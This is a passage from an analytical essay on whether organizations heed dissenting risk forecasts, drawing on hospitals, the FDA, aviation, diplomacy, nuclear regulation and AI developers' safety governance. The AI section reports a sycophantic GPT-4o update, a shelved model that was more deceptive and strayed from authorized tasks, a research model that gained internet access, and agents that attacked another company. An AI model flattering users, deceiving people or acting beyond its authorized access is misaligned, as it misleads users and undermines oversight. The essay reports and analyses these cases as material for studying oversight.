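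Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure, so making the riskier choice did not necessarily mean they thought the system had proved tougher than expected. A later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

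These choices were hypothetical, so they don't establish how often the same thing happens before real launches. They do suggest that an organization can dismiss dissenters' correct warnings even when no one is protecting a reputation. Tinsley has written that bad leadership sometimes keeps organizations from learning from near misses, but that more basic psychology also contributes.

### Studies that count every warning

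Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how often worried staff are right. A review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described feeling worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But the studies it covered were retrospective, which might have biased them, according to the review. It recommended recording nurses' worry systematically and then following the patients.

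In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) measured how often nurses' worries about patients were right at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses in four hospital units scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. The researchers collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts. On 492 occasions, a nurse's worry was serious enough to count as a possible deterioration. In 77% of these cases, reviewers who did not know the nurse's score agreed that the patient was getting significantly worse. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the others.

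By the stricter standard of whether the patient needed intensive care, the nurses were usually wrong. After a score of 3 or 4, the risk was only 2.6% per patient-day, though that was still 17 times the usual 0.15%. A doctor's visit costs little, so even a 2.6% risk could justify one if catching such a case early is worth more than about 38 visits.

The nurses' success rate may not apply to engineers or analysts. Nurses see many patients and quickly learn what happens to them, while a shuttle engineer might see one disaster in a career. Nurses also called a colleague about most of the patients who worried them, which may have led to some of the transfers. They usually weren't contradicting anybody, so the study measures the accuracy of staff worry more than that of dissent.

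Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration review new drugs and state their disagreements in writing. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the files on all 174 new drugs the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. They found disagreements in 42 of them, including 12 over whether to approve the drug. They did not check whether the disputed drugs later proved less safe. Such a check would also miss any drugs that dissenters had helped to stop, because the files cover only approved drugs.

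Research on internal whistleblowing comes closer to linking reports with results, although most of these reports concern misconduct, not forecasts. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes their study of reporting systems at more than 900 public companies. Companies that used their systems one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This suggests that reports are not merely a symptom of trouble, because companies with more of them should then have faced more lawsuits.

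But the active users were also more profitable, and in a smaller sample they tended to be better governed. Good management could have produced both the reports and the lower legal costs. Stubben and Welch also did not see the text of the reports, so they could not tell which ones were right.

The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization substantiated 44% of its reports. Organizations substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat but only 16% of complaints about retaliation. They were investigating themselves, so the low figure for retaliation could mean that most complaints were unfounded or that employers were reluctant to confirm them. It is also easier to check whether someone has stolen money than whether a product has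 a 10% chance of failing next year.

### What an organization should record

An organization that wants to know whether its dissenters are worth hearing has to record every decision of a given kind, including those nobody objected to. For each decision, it needs the official forecast and any dissenting forecast, dated before the outcome and stated as a probability, such as a 20% chance of having to withdraw the product within three months. The record should also keep each reviewer's view separate. MacGregor and colleagues questioned whether the public would still see disagreements after the Food and Drug Administration began replacing individual reviews with a single integrated one.

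The organization should also record what it did about each objection. If it delayed a launch, someone should inspect the equipment afterwards to see whether the danger was real. Otherwise, a correct warning will be recorded as a false alarm. Near misses should have a separate category. Someone other than the owner of the official forecast should classify the results, preferably without knowing who objected. The reviewers at the Mayo Clinic similarly worked without seeing the nurses' scores.

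After 200 decisions, the company in the example would still have only a rough estimate of how often its engineers' objections are correct. With 3 correct objections out of 23, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 34%. But even 3% is above the 1% needed to justify a delay. If the objections were unrelated to danger, they would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including at least three of the four dangerous decisions. A company that makes ten such decisions a year would need 20 years to collect this much evidence, so it would do better to also score its staff's smaller predictions, such as which tests will fail and which parts will need repair.

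## What happens to dissenting risk judgments inside AI developers?

People inside companies that build advanced AI argue mostly about forecasts that nobody can check yet. An ordinary company can eventually count how many of its engineers' objections were right, but AI developers have had less time to do this, and the worst outcomes they forecast, such as losing control of a system, would leave little chance to learn from the mistake.

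The most important risk forecasts inside AI developers concern whether a new model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, whether it is safe to release, and how fast AI is speeding up the research that produces the next model. An unwelcome answer means lost money or time for the people who own the official judgment, because a model that has crossed a threshold needs extra precautions, and an unreleased model earns nothing while rivals sell theirs.

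### Who advises and who decides

Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which precautions. Under the framework that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The company's leaders, whom the group advises, also appoint its members. OpenAI has since adopted stricter requirements for releases, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios.

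At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the 2025 version of the policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trustees may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so for the one published in August 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's share sale, he adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Sam McCandlish, the responsible scaling officer in November 2026, was one of the founders.

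Google DeepMind is harder to assess. The February 2025 version of its framework leaves approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as an AGI Safety Council, so outsiders can't tell whose standing depends on a particular judgment. Most of the public disputes took place at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind may have had fewer disputes or kept them private.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI, ran a pilot to examine AI developers from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and none of them had the right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

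### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone. But the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

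Unlike the testers' impressions, the numbers were skewed towards flattery, because the trial measured what people liked and people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had probably made the flattery worse. None of its evaluations before release measured flattery, so the testers, like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, had no figures to back up their unease.

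OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI wrote it after the failure, when a vague remark about tone would have seemed more meaningful than it had before. OpenAI did not report how often its testers thought an update felt off and were wrong. If they said so about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence. But even a weak warning might have justified a week's delay, which would have done the company little harm.

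This looks more like a poor decision than suppression. The people responsible for the launch heard the testers and considered what they said, but seem to have given very little weight to an impression with no number attached. An organization that always does that will miss many warnings, even if it silences no one.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It argued that the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had become too good for most of the company's tests to measure.

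Survey participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic then sent those five direct messages, and four switched to the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic still wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

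Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". These explanations may all be true. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had also disclosed the five original answers in an earlier document about the model.

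But following up on only one kind of answer biases a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose 4 of the 16 think the model will meet the threshold, 12 think it won't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The survey will show 6 people expecting the model to meet the threshold, 3 of them by mistake. If the company questions only those 6 and corrects the mistakes, it will count 3 people instead of 4, because the fourth is among the 10 it didn't question.

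METR had more serious objections. An employee who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to tick the same box, so 16 reassuring answers were compatible with a great deal of worry. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level. Its most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". In Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men, a subordinate has to guess what the boss thinks, but these employees could largely tell from the survey.

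METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. By then, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. So if the five employees thought the model would soon replace a researcher, they were probably wrong, and the official forecast was right even though the evidence for it was weak.

The criticism reached the public, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the sentence about the fifth employee. In its summary that May, METR (2026) advised readers to use the original review, so the correction did not erase the record of what Anthropic had first written.

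### Just below a factor of two

METR had also objected that Anthropic was asking too narrow a question, because AI could speed up research dramatically long before it replaced every researcher. Anthropic's policy now covers this possibility with a threshold for AI research that moves at twice its earlier pace. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling and if AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it.

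In the public version of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

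"Not yet by a factor of 2" could be Anthropic's honest best guess and still leave readers unaware of a large chance that it was wrong. If the best estimate is 1.97 and it is typically off by 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is at least 2. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and a better estimate was 1.77, the chance falls to 22%. The error sizes are invented for illustration.

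METR's main conclusions were milder than this criticism might suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

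This is the clearest recent example of a softened judgment, but the people who softened it were addressing the public, and executives could read the private version. The public version of the American estimate on Iraq had a similar fault, because it left out who had dissented over the aluminium tubes.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer either answer. Meeting the threshold commits it to more monitoring, security research and reporting, though not to a pause. But the company was about to sell shares, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI. An investor might be glad to hear that this was already happening. So it is hard to argue that the threat to the owners of the judgment explains the cautious wording. Anthropic may simply have reported its best guess and left out the doubt.

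The official judgment then changed quickly. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

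Anthropic's decision shows that it was not determined to protect its old estimate. METR had been questioning Anthropic's researchers since August and may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic has not said so. It also hasn't disclosed which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, so outsiders can't judge whether it changed its mind too late.

Anthropic's public estimate may have been too low, but outsiders at METR and Redwood Research had expected even less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% that year.

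Employees' figures can also look more damning than they are. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This doesn't contradict an official estimate of about 2, because the figures measure different things. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a rough conversion between them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

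Better models come from more computing power as well as from better methods. To double overall progress through methods alone, Cotra estimates that the methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, then

speed of improvement in methods = √(speed of researchers' work)

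so researchers must work between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. On this reasoning, employees who feel 12 times faster and an official who reports a doubling could both be right. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

### The evidence METR could not publish

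Few outsiders can check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

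The published evidence leaves much room for disagreement. Most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A combined score from many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see, and Brinsa reports that METR itself thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

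Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI that builds better AI is dangerous, explaining how to do it faster could increase the danger. The secrecy also protects the company's lead over its rivals and makes its judgments harder to challenge. An outsider can't tell from the redactions how much each consideration mattered.

Despite the redactions, METR was free to publish its main judgments about risk and to mention where a redaction mattered. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. So if METR is right, the redactions do not conceal a simple fact that would refute Anthropic.

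Anthropic had more control over an earlier review, in which METR researchers examined the company's August judgment on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company removed nothing and that its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. A right of veto can still influence reviewers who hope the company will invite them back, and nobody outside can measure this influence.

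In the August report, Anthropic also listed ways its own judgment on misalignment could be wrong. For example, models might be better at acting covertly than it believed, or might recognize more often that they were being tested.

### Doubts about the strongest models

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release could involve feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

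OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The employees were not clearly contradicting an official forecast. Neither company had released the models, and both had struggled to make them safe enough. The companies' leaders had expressed similar fears in public. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The sharper disagreement seems to be over what to do next, such as whether to keep the models for internal use, release them with safeguards or stop training them.

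The sources were anonymous and the article reports no probabilities or dated memos, so a later inquiry would have trouble working out who predicted what. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do, so the more than two dozen sources show that the worry exists at both companies, but not how common it is.

No one in the article describes an executive stopping a warning or punishing the person who gave it, though this could still have happened. Employees told a reporter about matters their employers keep secret, perhaps because they had given up on being heard inside their companies, or perhaps only because they wanted the public to know.

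### Employees who left

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026. In an October essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI laboratories to resemble nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). A week later, Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

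Robinson's criticism deserves attention because he knew the process from the inside and gave up a senior job. But accounts of his criticism do not describe a particular launch that he had called unsafe and OpenAI had approved anyway. He also helped produce OpenAI's official judgments, unlike the Thiokol engineers whose managers shut them out of the final decision. His main complaint is that haste makes OpenAI's judgments less reliable. If he is right, some dissenting forecasts may never have been made because nobody had time.

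Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned a month earlier with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI and later became chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, has put the chance of extinction at around 50%. Nobody can give such a forecast a useful Brier score, because no one would be left to score it if it came true, and survival would be a single outcome and therefore only weak evidence against a 50% chance.

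OpenAI once had a rule that could have kept such criticism private. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares and had not known about it. He also said the company had never taken any shares back. OpenAI then dropped the promise from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it.

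This was a protective rule in the strict sense, since it could silence a former employee without anyone at OpenAI invoking it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and policy at the company, refused to sign and spoke out. We don't know how many people kept quiet because they had signed. The rule covered every kind of criticism and applied only to people who had left, so it is weak evidence about what happened to warnings inside the company.

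### When the unwelcome judgment prevailed

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers and users intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

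OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The News International reported both decisions alongside Robinson's resignation, so OpenAI was holding back a model and halting its most valuable work at about the time he accused it of rushing.

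OpenAI gave up a product launch and nearly two weeks of training in a very competitive market when it made these decisions, which is good evidence that a safety judgment can override a commercial plan there. But there is no sign that anyone had to dissent, so the decisions are not quite the reverse of suppression. OpenAI's own tests produced the bad news, and its own head of safety announced it.

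OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Earlier in the year, a group of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, and the company was notifying more than 100 institutions about agents that had misbehaved. Another incident would have been very damaging. Executives may have decided differently than they had in 2025 because they had learned from their mistakes, or because going ahead had become riskier for them personally.

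The type of evidence had also changed. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o when the measurements were favourable but testers were uneasy, whereas it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when the measurements were bad. A better test of whether the company has changed would be whether it delays a model that passes every evaluation but still worries the experts who have used it. Outsiders might never hear of such a delay, so the public record probably understates how often dissent works.

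### Applying the four tests

| Case | Someone made the judgment before the outcome | It was better founded than the official one | The owner knew of it | The owner or a protective rule stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testers, 2025 | Yes, by OpenAI's later account | Partly, because they sensed a real problem but did not identify it | Yes | No, OpenAI considered it and launched anyway |
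| Five answers in Anthropic's survey, February 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Partly, because Anthropic questioned only these five and miscounted one |
| Anthropic's private doubts about acceleration, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, because they conveyed the uncertainty better | Yes | Only in public, where Anthropic left them out |
| Employees' doubts about unreleased models, November 2026 | Yes, since no outcome is known yet | Outsiders cannot tell | Probably, since the companies debated it | No sign of it |
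| Robinson's criticism of OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes, but as a general warning | Outsiders cannot tell | Not clear from public accounts | Not clear from public accounts |
| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | It was the official judgment | Yes | No, OpenAI shelved the model |

None of these cases is as clear as the American command's refusal to count the Vietnamese militias, or the night before Challenger's launch. Investigators in those cases had private cables and sworn testimony. If historians had only the command's press releases, they would have to guess at its motives. The best evidence about AI developers comes from the companies themselves and from reviewers whose access the companies control.

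### Leaders' forecasts of powerful AI

So far, dissenters have mostly rated the risks higher than the official forecast does. But a company's leaders may expect very powerful AI sooner than their employees do. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with such an official forecast, and cautions that most of its employees may not share it.

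Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon can also attract investors and recruits and persuade governments to act quickly, so the predicted date may work partly as a target, like a ship date. An employee who expects powerful AI to take another ten years might hesitate to contradict Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, just as they might hesitate to question a manager's ship date. But there is no public record of what Anthropic's staff as a whole believed, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone kept quiet.

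The forecast was also vague. Amodei and the company sometimes wrote that they "expect" powerful AI by that date and sometimes that it "could" arrive. Redwood Research interpreted this as a probability of about 50% and, in late 2025, put its own estimate at about 6%. Redwood proposed counting the forecast as wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly could not carry out AI research almost entirely without human help.

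Later evidence has favored Anthropic's view without confirming it. Redwood Research had expected AI to make engineers at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027. Anthropic's staff were already reporting a much larger effect in October 2026, though only in an informal poll. But when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers.

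If powerful AI arrives on time, a forecast of 50% will have a Brier score of 0.25 and a forecast of 6% will have a score of about 0.88 (lower scores are better). If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.25 and less than 0.01. Anyone at Anthropic who privately agreed with the 6% forecast could therefore turn out to have been much more or much less accurate than the company's leaders, but nobody will be able to check unless that person wrote the forecast down.

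## Which safeguards have kept unwelcome forecasts alive in other fields?

Someone who writes an unwelcome forecast has to get it to people who will weigh it, and usually wants to do so without losing their job. Aviation regulators, diplomats, nuclear inspectors, space engineers and intelligence officers have all built safeguards for such people, often after a disaster. Some safeguards make it less dangerous to speak, while others let a warning bypass the person it threatens or require that person to answer it.

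### Making it safe to report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had run into similar trouble that October, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, word of it spread only within United. The following May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program to collect such warnings from the whole industry. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the FAA had received none after six months.

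Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could fine them or suspend their licences. Their union said the reports could not go to the regulator and suggested NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator, also fought within the bureaucracy for strong guarantees of immunity. In April 1976, the two agencies opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which received about 400 reports a month from the start.

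When a pilot, controller or mechanic describes an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, two experienced analysts read the report within five working days. They may phone with questions. Then they return the strip that carries the person's name, as proof of the report, and destroy the original report. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) forbids the FAA to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the person broke the rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days, had no violations in the previous five years and did not reveal a lack of competence. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2010), nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality.

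By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not notice in bad weather. After another, the FAA began correcting charts that gave pilots and Chicago's controllers different directions for the same holding pattern. Airlines have copied the idea, and the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 related programs at 262 operators.

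The jump from no reports to 400 a month is unusually good evidence that fear had kept people silent, since the people and aircraft were mostly the same. But the recipient of the reports and the strength of the immunity changed at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. The reports also don't show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them.

A pilot who tells NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about misreading a chart is seldom contradicting an official forecast, and NASA cannot correct the hazards that pilots report. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an airline captain used the system to call the aircraft's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." The captain could report this safely, but the MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

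NASA set up a similar confidential reporting system for its own staff in 1987, after the Challenger disaster. Employees mail their concerns to a contractor, who removes their names before passing on the reports, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. NASA closes a case only after finishing the repairs. Staff had used the system at least 808 times by 2020. It had been running for about 15 years when Columbia was lost, but an anonymous letter would have been little help to the engineers who wanted pictures of the damaged wing, because they needed an answer within days from the managers running the flight.

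### Going around the owner

A dissent channel is meant for people who are willing to speak but cannot get past the owner of the official forecast. The State Department opened the US government's oldest one in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American citizens who work directly for the department can write to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff and usually get a reply within 60 days. The rules forbid reprisals, but they don't require anyone to investigate the message or answer its arguments.

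On 13 July 2021, about two dozen officials at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. *Secret State Department cable warned of Afghan collapse in July, report says* (Massie, 2021) reports that they felt others had dismissed their concerns as alarmist. The government fell on 15 August, before the last troops had left, so even this warning may have been too optimistic about the timing.

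The dissent channel had carried an unwelcome forecast to the top of the department a month before the outcome. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told Congress that he read such messages and took them into account. It is hard to check what difference this one made. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt for refusing to hand over the cable and the department's reply. A retired diplomat defended the secrecy in Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* because it protects the people who write the messages. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning how often the messages are right or whether anyone acts on them.

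Opinions of the channel therefore rest mostly on anecdotes. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes messages that led to policy reviews or shifted timetables. In 2013, for instance, the diplomat David Holmes criticized how the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the diplomats' association credited his message with making leaders reconsider. But in The Foreign Service Journal (2011), Hannah Gurman argued that the channel had had little effect on foreign policy in 40 years. She argued that it had succeeded mainly in quieting dissent in a way the public could support, and the official who helped create it had said, "we want to keep it in the house."

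Diplomats use the State Department's Dissent Channel much more under leaders who seem to welcome it. They sent about 19 messages a year under President Carter (75 in four years) and 7 a year over the next 12 years (84 in total). One person wrote some of the Carter-era messages, which explains part of the difference. But the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, which draws on dozens of interviews from the 1980s, found that many officers were by then openly afraid to use the channel.

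Diplomats had some reason to be wary of using the State Department's Dissent Channel. In 1994, Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used it to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin. The department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and the Secretary of State reprimanded Smith, who stayed in the job. The foreign service also dismisses diplomats who go too long without promotion. In *Fidelity, Dissent, and Hypocrisy*, Rohit Nepal objects to a new promotion standard that requires officers to resolve uncertainty in favour of "fidelity to one's chain of command". Nepal holds office in the diplomats' association and is therefore a party to the dispute, but such a standard could plausibly deter dissent whatever protection the channel's rules offer.

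In March 2025, staff used the channel to send a cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed. USAID once had its own channel, which its deputy administrator, Donald Steinberg, helped create in 2011. He remembered one person using it. After he left in 2013, a series of temporary replacements followed, and he thought the channel had probably been forgotten during the turnover.

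#### Nuclear regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, goes further by ruling on who is right. It created its "differing professional opinion" process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. An employee who disputes a decision submits a written case. A panel of at least three people, normally from outside the chain of command, interviews staff and reads internal documents. One panellist should come from a list the dissenter provides. A senior official then decides, and the dissenter can appeal and ask the agency to publish the file. Since 2006, a simpler process has let staff refuse to endorse a document while it is still a draft.

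The process sometimes changes the agency's position. In 2019, an employee who had lost a dispute over reactor fuel appealed, and the NRC clarified its policies and thanked the employee. But cases have often taken 200 to 300 days instead of the recommended 120. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed about three differing opinions and 15 objections to drafts a year, at an agency that makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, warns against using these counts to measure success, because they can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A low count could mean that staff are afraid, or that they settle most disagreements informally.

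In an NRC survey reported by Government Executive (2014), three-quarters of the respondents who had formally objected said they received worse performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. According to the agency's own study of reprisals, included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), such surveys should be read with caution because few people took part and they were reporting what they believed had happened. The agency's inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings had fallen just after they objected. But some ratings fall every year, and the inspector general could not establish that the objections were the reason.

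In the same study, the share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. The dissent process was already 18 years old in 1998, so it is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. In 2015, about 15% of staff said they would not use either process, and 82% of those, or about one in eight of all staff, feared the consequences. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop at which former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve the process.

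The files can also be useful to outsiders. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior members of Congress asked the NRC for every formal objection its staff had filed against a sweeping revision of its rules, along with management's replies. An agency that settles disagreements by conversation has no such records to hand over. But employees who expect Congress to read their objections may write them differently, or not at all.

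#### Engineers with their own authority

After the Columbia disaster, investigators recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements to engineers who did not answer to the managers responsible for schedules and budgets. NASA eventually adopted a version of this, in which "technical authorities" have their own chain of command and funding, and a program manager needs their agreement to waive a technical requirement. These engineers don't have to prove that a launch is unsafe, as the Thiokol engineers felt they had to before the Challenger launch.

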